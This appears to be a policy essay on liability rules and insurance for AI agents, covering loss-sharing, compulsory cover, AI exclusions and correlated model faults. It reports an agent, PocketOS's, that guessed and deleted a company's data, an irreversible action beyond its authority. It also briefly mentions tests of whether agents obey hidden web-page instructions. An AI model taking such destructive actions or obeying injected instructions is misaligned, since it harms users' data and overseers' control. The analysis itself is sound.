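A compromise that makes each company pay a fixed share of every loss would weaken both companies' incentives to take precautions. A company that pays for half of the harm counts only half of the harm its precautions prevent. The table shows what happens if the two companies can't settle the matter by contract.

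| Deployer's share of each loss | Deployer takes care? | Developer makes the fix? | Care, fix and expected harm per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | No | $5,000 |
| 70% | Yes | No | $5,000 |
| 60% | Yes | Yes | $4,000 |
| 50% | No | Yes | $5,500 |
| 0% | No | Yes | $5,500 |

Once the developer has made the fix, the deployer's care costs $2,000 and prevents $3,500 of expected harm. Under an equal split, that care saves the deployer only $1,750, so the deployer doesn't take it. At a 70 percent share the deployer takes care, but the developer skips the fix because it costs $500 and saves the developer only $450. Both take precautions only if the deployer's share is between about 57 and 67 percent, and a court is unlikely to find that range.

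Sometimes no split of the loss will persuade both companies to take worthwhile precautions. Suppose each could spend $800 a year on a further precaution that prevents $1,200 of harm. With an equal split, each would save only $600 by spending $800, so neither would do it. Both would do it only if each bore more than two-thirds of the loss, which is impossible.

Economists once took this as an argument against any sharing of losses. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) explains that the problem disappears if parties share only the losses that occur when everyone has taken due care. The article is about an injurer and a victim, but the reasoning also works for two injurers. If only one company was careless, it pays for everything, and if both were careful, they split the bill. In the example, with an equal split, a careful deployer expects to pay $2,750 for care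 and damages, compared with $5,000 for a careless one. The developer expects to pay $1,250 with the fix and $3,000 without it. Both therefore take their precautions, and the shop recovers its losses in every case.

Courts would still have to judge how careful each company had been, which may be hard when care leaves few traces. But the two companies, which hold most of the records, would argue about this after the victim had been paid. Joint and several liability would allow this, provided the company that paid could recover the other's share. American law generally reserves it for defendants at fault, so lawmakers would have to extend it to accidents that neither company could reasonably have prevented. They might also need to restrict contracts that pass the developer's share back to the deployer, as Colorado does in discrimination cases.

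Other proposals concern how to divide the bill. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would borrow from the Superfund law on toxic sites. Each company that contributed would be presumed to owe a share unless it could show otherwise, so victims wouldn't have to prove each company's exact contribution. The developer's share would shrink if someone further down the chain had removed its safeguards, which would give deployers a reason to leave them on.

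*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from computing hardware to records of what the system did. It proposes registering which company controls each layer and holding that company liable for failures that arise there. Liability is clear when only one layer fails, but several failed at PocketOS, and a better choice in any one of them might have saved the data.

Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. If the agent changed its own intermediate goals without checking with anyone, responsibility would move towards the developer, partly through strict products liability. For example, the Davos agent's log might show that its user had authorised it to seek meetings but never to buy a sponsorship. Such a log is useful evidence, but the point where an agent goes wrong isn't always where someone could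 most easily have stopped it. PocketOS's agent went wrong when it guessed, which suggests a fault in the model, yet keeping one token off the machine would have prevented the deletion with almost no effort.

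## Can liability insurance make deployers safer?

An insurer that inspected PocketOS before selling it a policy might have found the stray token and charged Crane more until he removed it. Most deployers that could never pay for a $10 million accident can pay a yearly premium, so compulsory insurance could influence companies that stay careless under strict liability. But an insured company also has less to lose from an accident. Insurance makes agents safer if the insurer can identify careful deployers and charges them less, but otherwise it mostly makes agents scarcer.

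### A bill every year

A deployer with $2.5 million can escape most of the cost of a rare accident by going bankrupt, but it has to pay a compulsory insurance premium each year before the agent can run.

In the 2005 article on minimum assets, Shavell describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected loss is $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the premium is $5,000. A precaution that cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent reduces the uninsured person's expected loss by $100, but it reduces the premium by $500 if the insurer prices the risk correctly.

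The higher cost is also why companies with few assets don't buy cover unless they have to. A deployer with $2.5 million that takes no care expects to lose $2,500 a year. Taking care and buying full cover would cost it $5,000, including a $3,000 premium, of which $2,250 would pay for losses that the shop would otherwise bear. Shavell proved in 1986 that a company that weighs risks by their average cost never buys cover if it owns less than the harm it could cause. A company that dislikes risk buys cover only if it has enough assets to protect. Overconfident founders probably buy even less.

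*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI, as it already is for most American drivers. The duty could fall on developers or deployers.

Insurance may make agents more common among companies that can pay for the harm their agents cause. Suppose each of the 100 companies owns $12 million, and its owners would pay $8,000 a year to avoid a 0.03 percent chance of losing $10 million. Without insurance, they run an agent only if it is worth more than $10,000, so 50 agents run. With a $3,000 policy covering that loss, 75 run. These companies buy insurance voluntarily, and Shavell sees no reason for the state to interfere. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would make people careless.

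### What the insurer can see

Moral hazard means that a company has less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose every company in the worked example has $2.5 million and must buy $10 million of cover under strict liability. Insurers compete, so premiums equal expected claims.

| Rule | Care per agent | Premium | Agents running | Expected harm a year | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
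| No insurance | $0 | None | 87 or 88 | $875,000 | $109,000 |
| Compulsory cover, insurer sees care | $2,000 | $3,000 | 75 | $225,000 | $562,500 |
| Compulsory cover, insurer can't see care | $0 | $10,000 | 50 | $500,000 | $250,000 |

If the insurer can see whether a deployer takes precautions, a deployer that spends $2,000 on them saves $7,000 on its premium. Every deployer that runs agents therefore takes precautions, and the outcome is the best possible, even though none of them could pay for an accident on its own.

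If insurers can't tell whether a deployer takes care, it pays the same premium either way and saves $2,000 by taking none. Insurers expect this and charge $10,000. Agents become scarcer, but each one is as dangerous as it would be with no liability.

Society still gains more than it would without insurance, because these deployers were careless anyway and the premium deters them from deploying agents worth less than $10,000. If the companies had $5 million each, the same rule would reduce society's gain. Without insurance, they take care under strict liability, and society gains about $557,000 a year. With full cover from an insurer that can't see whether they take care, they would become careless and the gain would fall to $250,000.

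Lawmakers can avoid most of that damage by making deployers buy only enough cover to make up for the assets they lack. Shavell found that most of the American laws he examined work roughly this way. A company with $5 million would buy $5 million of cover and could still lose all its own money in an accident, so it would take care even if the insurer could not observe its precautions, and 75 agents would run. A company with $2.5 million would remain careless because it has too little to lose to justify spending $2,000 on care.

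### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets?

Shavell's 2005 article compares this kind of insurance rule with a minimum asset rule. If insurers can observe how much care people take, the best insurance rule is always better than the best asset rule. His proof takes any asset minimum and finds a level of cover whose premium is about equal to it. The two rules then exclude the same people, but those who buy insurance take more care than they would under the asset rule.

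The difference is large in the earlier case where half of the companies own $10 million, half own $2.5 million, and each runs its own agent.

| Rule | Agents running | Expected harm a year | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 81 | $550,000 | $336,000 |
| $10 million asset minimum | 37 or 38 | $112,500 | $281,000 |
| Compulsory cover for missing assets, insurer sees care | 75 | $225,000 | $562,500 |
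| Compulsory cover for missing assets, insurer can't see care | 62 or 63 | $362,500 | $406,000 |

Insurance does better here even when insurers can't see how much care a company takes, because it keeps the poorer companies' most valuable agents running. It also stops careless contractors from undercutting careful ones. An insured contractor that takes no care has to charge customers $10,000, while a careful contractor with enough assets of its own charges $5,000.

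Shavell shows that an asset rule can still be better when insurers can't see how careful a company is. Paying a premium leaves the company with less money to lose, which slightly weakens its reason to be careful. In his numerical example, care costs 2.49 and saves a person with assets of 50 an expected 2.50, so even a very small premium makes that person careless. The example proves the point, but it relies on care saving only 0.01 more than it costs. When accidents are as rare as in the worked example, premiums are tiny compared with a company's assets, and this effect hardly matters.

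Compulsory insurance also excludes people who can't afford the premium, so it may be best to require cover for less than the full harm. Exclusion is a bigger problem for drivers than for companies, which may be able to borrow against an agent's future earnings.

These results concern precautions that make accidents less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied precautions that make accidents less harmful, such as rollback for an AI agent. They found that it could then be best to allow the activity only for people who can pay for the harm they cause. The choice between requiring insurance and requiring assets may therefore depend on which precautions matter most for a given kind of agent.

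### How insurers influence care

A deductible is the part of each loss that the insured company pays itself. In the worked example, a deductible above about $2.86 million makes a company take care, even if the insurer can't see what precautions it takes. But a company with only $2.5 million can't pay that much, so deductibles don't work on the companies that most need a reason to be careful.

Audits give companies a reason to deploy agents carefully. An insurer could check an agent's permissions, backups and approval settings before setting the premium, and it wouldn't have to check every company. Suppose it audited three companies in ten each year and charged any it found careless $10,000 instead of $3,000. A company that saved $2,000 by skipping care would expect to pay an extra $2,100 in premiums, slightly more than it saved.

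An insurer can require certain precautions as a condition of cover, or refuse to insure a company. Where insurance is compulsory, a company that every insurer refuses is in effect banned from deploying agents. Insurers can also monitor customers continuously, which is more thorough than a yearly audit. Some car insurers track how their customers drive, and an AI insurer could ask for access to an agent's logs.

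Finally, an insurer can refuse to pay a claim. Insurers often accept what customers write on their applications and investigate only those who later make a claim. If an answer was false in some important way, the insurer may cancel the policy. A careless deployer with $2.5 million that lied about its precautions would therefore risk losing everything. That risk has an expected cost of $2,500 a year, so the deployer would do better to spend $2,000 on care. This works like a negligence rule with the insurer as judge, with the same threshold of $2 million in assets. It also has the same weakness, because the insurer needs evidence of what the deployer did. Unlike a court, an insurer can require customers to keep that evidence.

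But refusing claims can hurt the victim. If the insurer doesn't pay, the shop recovers only $2.5 million of its $10 million loss. A compulsory insurance law could make the insurer pay the shop first and then pursue the deployer for the money.

### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. They argue that competition pushes insurers to find cheap precautions, because safer customers cost less to cover and lower premiums win business. An insurer also loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas a regulator usually doesn't. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* is a condensed version of their article.

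Insurers can also give deployers a choice. A regulator might require human approval for every deletion by an agent, but an insurer could instead take $1,000 off the premium of deployers that require such approval. Deployers would then do so if it cost them less than $1,000.

An insurer with many customers also gains when one policyholder's precautions help other policyholders. Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars, deters thieves from stealing other people's cars as well. Car owners buy too few of these devices, so insurers often give a 20 percent discount to those who install one.

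This could solve part of the problem with the $500 fix, which deployers wouldn't buy if they couldn't tell whether the developer had made it. An insurer covering thousands of deployers could test the agent once for all of them and take $1,500 off the premium for the safer version. In the example, deployers would then use 80 agents, with $120,000 of expected harm.

Sceptics, including Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, reply that most of these tools only limit a problem that insurance creates. A deductible gives a company a reason to be careful, but so would having no insurance. Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz see deductibles as the absence of insurance rather than a way for insurers to control behaviour. This objection is good when the company could have paid for the harm itself, but much weaker for a company with $2.5 million, which was careless before it had insurance.

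Insurers may also find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than to reduce accidents. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's finding that insurers covering workplace discrimination mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. An AI insurer might tell deployers to keep fewer logs. Strict liability removes one reason to do so, because the deployer pays whether or not the logs show carelessness. But a deployer could still avoid paying by hiding its agent's part in an accident, so insurers should also have to accept a logging requirement.

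Trout offers a framework that tries to predict when insurance reduces harm overall. Trout works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research. Trout first asks what makes companies careless without insurance, such as too few assets, competitive pressure or overconfidence. If nothing does, insurance can't improve their behaviour and may make it worse. Trout then asks whether insurers are likely to overcome moral hazard, which depends on the customers, the risk, the type of insurer and the insurance market.

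Insurance can help more when accidents harm strangers than when they harm customers. Trout expects insurers to work hardest at prevention when potential losses are very large and the policyholders are big companies. Specialist insurers do well at prevention, especially mutuals, which their policyholders own. Clear, strict liability also helps because it makes legal manoeuvres less effective.

By these criteria, the case for insuring ordinary deployers is mixed. Many have few assets and could harm strangers, so insurance could make a difference. But they are numerous, small and very different from one another, so inspecting each one may cost more than it saves. Trout applies the framework to the largest AI developers and prefers a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks to a broad, shallow one. Requiring insurance from every company with an office agent would be a very broad mandate. Compulsory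 insurance would make more sense for deployers whose agents can do millions of dollars of damage to others.

### Fuel tanks

Some of the best evidence that premiums can change behaviour comes from underground fuel tanks, which pollute groundwater when they leak. In the 1990s Michigan ended a public programme that paid to clean up leaks, and tank owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. This prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years, a benefit of more than $400 million.

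The study compares insurance priced by risk with public cover that mostly wasn't, so it comes close to testing the two kinds of compulsory cover in the worked example. Owners responded by replacing or closing leak-prone tanks, so the fall in leaks reflects both more care and less activity. The Texas insurance law for oil producers had a similar mix of effects.

An insurer can easily check a tank's age and design. It can probably check an agent's permissions and backups about as easily, if the deployer lets it see the agent's settings. It is much harder for the insurer to know whether an employee reads the commands before approving them.

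### Cars and workplaces

The evidence from cars is less favourable. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that wider insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths in American states between 1970 and 1998, a period when many states made insurance compulsory. Insurers at the time could see drivers' ages and past accidents but knew little about how they drove from day to day.

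Newer technology lets insurers see more. Trout describes a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of American drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer while they were monitored. Drivers who refuse monitoring may need it most, but they might respond differently.

Software agents are easier to monitor than drivers in some ways. Many run on a developer's or cloud company's servers, which already record what the agents do, so an insurer might get much of the information it needs without visiting each deployer. But deployers would have to agree to share records that may contain their customers' data.

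Compulsory insurance for injuries at work is a more encouraging example. American states made employers responsible for these injuries regardless of fault, mostly in the 1910s. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But machinery and working practices also changed a great deal over that period, and without a comparison group, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from insurance.

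Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that premiums based on an employer's own injury record improved safety, especially at larger firms. A big factory has enough injuries each year for its record to reflect how careful it is, but a small workshop might go years without one whether it is careful or not.

This is an even bigger problem for rare accidents with AI agents. An insurer can learn almost nothing from a deployer's clean record when even careless companies have an accident only once in 1,000 years. An insurer that covered all 75 careful agents in the worked example would see one accident about every 44 years. It would have to base its prices on deployers' precautions, and it might take decades to learn that those prices were wrong.

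### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is probably the closest comparison. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that it has done little to reduce risk in more than two decades. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers didn't know how often they happened or what they cost. The data insurers did have went out of date as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers received an unexpected surge of claims over ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

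Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were careful. They relied on long questionnaires, which missed important details about how companies had set up their defences. More thorough checks risked driving customers to competitors. So insurers mostly based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less.

A premium based on revenue may not even discourage firms from running more agents. If a marketing firm pays $10,000 a year for cover however many agents it runs, the premium might deter it from running a first agent, but not from adding nine more. To deter that, premiums would have to depend at least on the number of agents and what they can do.

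Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI agents to be even harder to insure. Few laws require companies to report an agent's mistakes, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff are more optimistic about self-driving cars because crashes are visible and common enough for insurers to study.

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks insurers have begun to learn from it. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and many insist on protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but point out that insurers often lack good evidence about which protections work best. One reason is that the lawyers insurers hire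 after an attack may not want anyone to record which defences were missing.

Neither side offers a measurement of how many attacks cyber insurance has prevented. The profits Trout cites show that insurers have learned to charge enough overall, which they can do without making anyone safer. Trout argues that even crude premiums are useful because they discourage excessive activity. The worked example supports this for deployers with $2.5 million, but not for those that would have taken care without insurance.

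AI insurers do have one advantage in that they can test an agent cheaply by trying to make it fail. Tests could show, for example, whether an agent obeys hidden instructions in a web page. They reveal less about the deployer, who might give a well-behaved agent far too much access after the test. Both sides of the debate support laws that would make companies disclose more about risks and incidents, which would help insurers set prices.

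### Insurance without liability

A liability policy covers only what the insured company legally owes. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about advanced AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that a company with no liability has nothing to insure. Making insurance compulsory wouldn't help, because without liability, premiums wouldn't reflect the harm the company might do.

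Suppose gaps in the law left deployers owing damages for only one accident in ten. Even if the insurer saw everything, the premium would be $1,000 without care and $300 with it. No company would spend $2,000 on precautions to save $700 in premiums, so 95 agents would run without them. Deployers in the example take care only if the law makes them pay for more than about 29 percent of the harm. Compulsory insurance in Germany would likewise do little about lost sales, for which deployers there generally owe nothing.

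Some American states adopted "no-fault" car insurance, under which injured people claim mainly from their own insurers and drivers owe each other less. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that this reduction in liability raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. A driver's insurer still has reason to encourage safe driving, but it doesn't pay for the harm the driver does to people in other cars.

Victims' insurers can usually do little to make injurers careful. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that health insurers rarely know which products their customers use. Similarly, a shop's insurer can't inspect every company whose agent might visit the shop's website, but it could encourage the shop to limit requests and keep a spare server.

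Relying on victims' own insurance may be cheaper, though. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that broad strict liability would make people pay twice for the same protection, once through their own policies and again through the higher prices companies charge to cover their liability insurance. Even if strict liability made AI safer, he writes, the extra insurance could cost people more than the added safety was worth.

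Whether insurance overheads would cancel the gain from strict liability depends largely on how well negligence law works. In the worked example, if courts can tell exactly how careful a deployer was, society's gain from strict liability is only a tenth of deployers' insurance premiums, so modest overheads would cancel it. If victims can never prove carelessness, the gain is two and a half times the premiums.

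## Will insurers cover AI agents?

The worked example assumes that every deployer can find an insurer. In late 2026, a mid-sized company with well-documented safeguards probably can. A small firm is more likely to rely on an ordinary business policy that doesn't mention AI, and insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to those policies. A few specialists sell cover for agents, but their policy limits are low compared with the damage that one faulty model could do through thousands of deployers at once.

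### Policies that don't mention AI

Suppose a builder's AI agent orders the wrong bolts, and a sign falls on a passer-by. The builder's general liability policy covers injuries to other people. If it contains no terms about AI, the insurer will probably have to pay. Lawyers call this unstated coverage "silent AI", as Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). Insurers had the same problem with hacking about 20 years ago, when they found that ordinary policies covered losses they had never priced.

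*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 study by Trout and colleagues, reports that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. The figure comes from the broker Aon and can only be a rough estimate, because many insurers have no data on their exposure and don't ask customers about it, according to a warning quoted in the study.

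Silent cover gives deployers very little reason to be careful, because the insurer set the premium without asking about agents. If all 100 companies in the worked example already had silent cover for the full $10 million, strict liability would at first have the same result as no liability, except that the insurers would compensate the shops. At renewal, the insurers could raise premiums, ask about precautions or exclude AI.

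### The new exclusions

Most American general liability insurers base their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published AI exclusions as optional additions to policies, effective from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of three of them.

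| Form | Losses it removes when they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

ISO's definition includes any learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", which describes nearly every current agent, along with chatbots that only answer questions. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a builder who used AI for one cost estimate might lose cover for a later claim on the whole project.

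Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to builders, searched regulators' files for AI exclusions. It found none in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Each state's records are counted separately, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably appears 40 times. Nearly all the exclusions were for policies that small businesses commonly buy, including general liability and errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes.

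Some of the biggest American insurers are filing AI exclusions. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", names Liberty Mutual, Great American, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and CNA as leading filers. About 40 percent of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company's first policy reaches its limit. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own wording.

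By late April, regulators had approved about 41 percent of the AI exclusions in Big "I"'s data and rejected fewer than 1 percent, usually because the wording was too broad, lacked a proper definition or conflicted with a state's AI law. Trout and colleagues give an approval rate of over 80 percent. The difference may come from how each source counted undecided filings.

Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. Big "I" calls the forms a "back-pocket tool" that insurers may apply only to their riskiest customers. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) notes that it may not be clear how widely the forms are used until renewals come in. The filings are therefore better evidence of what insurers want to be able to do than of how many deployers have lost cover.

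The ISO forms also matter less for office agents than for robots and builders. Standard general liability policies already exclude electronic data from their definition of tangible property, so they probably wouldn't have paid for much of the damage to a shop's systems in the worked example. Cyber and professional policies are more relevant to office agents. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites research on professional liability by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers moved away from policies that don't mention AI and toward either covering it explicitly or excluding it completely.

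Insurers are mostly acting before losses arrive. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, who spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date". Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance, so it has a reason to dislike exclusions. But its executives make a good point that once AI is part of most of what a business does, insurers and customers will find it very hard to agree on which losses arose from it.

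### Policies written for agents

Armilla AI, a Canadian company that sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, says it launched the first liability policy dedicated to AI in April 2025. It offers limits of up to $25 million per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026). The policy covers claims over an agent's wrong decisions or misuse of tools, and Armilla evaluates the customer's AI system as part of each policy. Its rival Testudo offers up to $9.25 million for claims over what generative AI produces, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*. The highest limit that Trout and colleagues found for any such policy was $50 million.

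These sellers advertise their coverage limits but not their prices. Trout and colleagues call the policies expensive, in short supply and often narrow in scope. Some insurers instead add AI cover to a cyber or professional policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses.

The sellers also differ in how much they check. Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" such as the customer's model provider and what the business uses AI for. A price like that can discourage a company from using agents for dangerous work, but it won't fall if the company removes a stray token. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, has auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and bases the price on how safe the agent proves to be. AIUC is much closer to the insurer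 in the worked example that can see how much care a company takes.

Small firms have fewer options. Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product replaced the cover that the ISO exclusions remove. An admitted product comes from an insurer that a state licenses and whose forms the state reviews. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. According to the anonymous website AgentInsured, HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. If that is right, small firms can replace some of the lost cover for injury and property damage.

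### Past losses say little

Insurers usually price policies using past claims. For AI agents, the few claims that exist may already be out of date. Trout and colleagues cite research finding that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent at the end of a one-year policy can handle tasks eight times as long as at the start. It may have become more reliable by then, but its deployer has probably also given it more important work.

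The size of a loss is also hard to judge. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline a few hundred dollars, while the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. A court may award far less or nothing, but an insurer still has to decide how much to set aside for such a claim.

### A thousand policies, one model

Insurers can tolerate uncertainty about each customer if accidents happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 careful deployers from the worked example. Each has a 0.03 percent chance a year of causing a $10 million accident, so claims average $3 million a year, or $3,000 per policy. The insurer pays nothing in about three years out of four, and a $30 million reserve, enough for three accidents, covers the claims in all but about one year in 3,800.

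Now suppose the only danger is a fault in a model that all 1,000 agents use, and that it would make each of them wreck a shop's systems on the same day. The chance of this is still 0.03 percent, and claims still average $3 million, a year. But if the fault occurs, the insurer owes $10 billion.

| | Independent accidents | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | $3 million | $3 million |
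| Chance of any claim in a year | 26% | 0.03% |
| Reserve to pay in full in all but one year in 3,500 | $30 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of the reserve per policy, at 5% | $1,500 | $500,000 |

The last row assumes that investors want 5 percent a year for putting their money at risk. The premium for an agent is then about $4,500 if accidents are independent and about $503,000 if they are shared. Nobody would buy the second policy, because the agent earns its deployer at most $20,000.

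An insurer might also sell the linked policies cheaply without noticing the danger. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. Taken alone, the independent policies would require $20 million in capital, but the linked ones would require none, because the fault occurs less than once in 200 years.

Real agents fall between the two cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold more than 80 percent of the market for selling businesses access to models, according to Trout and colleagues, who cite Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Three cloud companies provide about 60 percent of the computing that agents run on. Security researchers found a weakness that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

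Trout and colleagues give reasons to think the danger from shared faults is still manageable. Each developer sells several models that fail in different ways, companies fix flaws quickly, and many products can switch to another developer's model. Switching helps with an outage, but it can't restore data an agent has already deleted. No shared fault had yet caused a major loss when the study appeared.

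For now, the study advises insurers to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. If such faults account for a tenth of the risk in the worked example, excluding them would reduce average claims only from $3,000 to $2,700 per policy, but the insurer would no longer need $10 billion. After a shared fault, the shops would then depend on the deployers' own money, or on the developer if the law made it pay.

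Such an exclusion would also cause disputes. PocketOS's agent guessed when it should have stopped, which an insurer could call a fault in the model. Crane could reply that the stray token and the instant delete command caused the loss. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers can't enforce the exclusion without detailed logs. Even with logs, this case would be hard to settle.

### Pricing by tests

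The study's main proposal is to base prices on tests of the agent as it is now, instead of on past losses. Insurers would start with expected loss:

severity × probability × exposure

The insurer would use adversarial tests, in which experts try to make the agent fail, to estimate how severe a failure could be, and tests under ordinary conditions to estimate how often the agent fails. It would base exposure on how much the company uses the agent, not on the company's revenue. It would then adjust the price for the agent's design, the industry and the risk of shared faults, and add a profit margin.

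Insurers will struggle to estimate the risk of rare accidents from tests of this kind. If an agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year, the worked example's 0.03 percent yearly risk means one accident in about 33 million tasks. An insurer would need about that many ordinary test runs to expect to see one. Adversarial tests find failures much faster, but they don't show how often those failures would happen in normal use.

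Overestimating risk affects the number of agents more than it affects care. Suppose an insurer can tell careful deployers from careless ones but overestimates every risk by half. It charges $4,500 with care and $15,000 without it. Deployers still benefit from spending $2,000 on care because it lowers the premium by $10,500, but only 67 or 68 agents run instead of 75. Tests that rank deployers correctly but misjudge the size of their risks can therefore still make agents safer, though an insurer that overestimates those risks will also reduce the number of agents.

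Trout and colleagues point to nuclear power, where insurers priced accidents accurately by the 1970s despite little data, partly because they sent engineers to inspect the plants. Such inspections wouldn't be worthwhile for a shop assistant's ordering agent, though. The researchers expect frequent, laborious audits at first. Later, developers and cloud companies would give insurers records of how customers use their agents, which would make small policies cheaper to sell.

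Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which would profit if insurers adopted these ideas. AIUC also maintains one of the four AI safety standards that the study compares, and the only one the study describes as requiring agents to reach set scores in tests. Three other authors list AIUC as their employer. Several more work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the broker Aon, and QBE also backs Testudo. The study discloses AIUC's interest in the standard and says that not every author endorses every claim. These ties are a reason to be wary of the study's optimism, though they don't make its account of the market wrong.

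The most optimistic claim is that by 2030 large companies could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by combining policies from several insurers. Even $1 billion would be a twentyfold increase from $50 million in about four years. The forecast is better read as a plan than as a prediction, because the study makes it conditional on insurers sharing incident data and agreeing on standards and wording, and acknowledges that competition discourages both.

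### If the law changed now

The limits, exclusions and filings are on record. How this market would respond to strict liability or compulsory insurance is an inference from them.

Companies that can document their safeguards could probably buy cover if their agents are unlikely to cause more than about $25 million in damage. Armilla says its customers range from growing AI companies to very large corporations, and that it focuses on fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. The biggest deployers may need more cover than any insurer sells, but they can pay for many accidents themselves.

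Small deployers may find it too expensive to prove that they are careful. Suppose an audit costs $6,000 a year. A careful company with one agent would pay $2,000 for precautions, $6,000 for the audit and a $3,000 premium, or $11,000 in total. It would save $1,000 by taking no precautions and buying a $10,000 policy from an insurer that doesn't check. If every company were in this position, 50 agents would run, all without precautions. A careful company with ten similar agents could spread the audit over all of them and pay $5,600 for each. Compulsory insurance would therefore favour large deployers until audits became cheaper.

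If insurance were compulsory, companies would have to stop deploying agents that earn less than their insurance costs, and agents that could do too much damage for any insurer to accept. Some of these agents shouldn't be deployed anyway. But an insurer might also refuse a safe agent because checking its safety would cost too much, or because the insurer already covers too many customers using the same model.

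If the law imposed strict liability without requiring insurance, many small firms would go uninsured, some without knowing it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, says that most companies haven't bought AI policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that many have lost the AI cover they had. An uninsured firm with $2.5 million wouldn't take care, because it would have too little to lose. People running agents at home would mostly be uninsured under either law, because nobody checks whether they have a policy.

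A change in the law is a shared risk because it can raise the cost of every policy at once. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American general liability market close to collapse in the 1980s. If a legislature suddenly made deployers strictly liable, insurers whose policies don't mention AI would owe more than they had priced for. Many already have an approved AI exclusion they could add at the next renewal, which could remove the insurance that would have paid victims.

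Legislators could reduce this danger by giving more than a year's notice, since most business policies last a year. If they made insurance compulsory, they could limit the requirement to the amount of cover that insurers sell. A $10 million requirement would be within Armilla's limit but slightly above Testudo's.

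## What about harms too large for anyone to pay?

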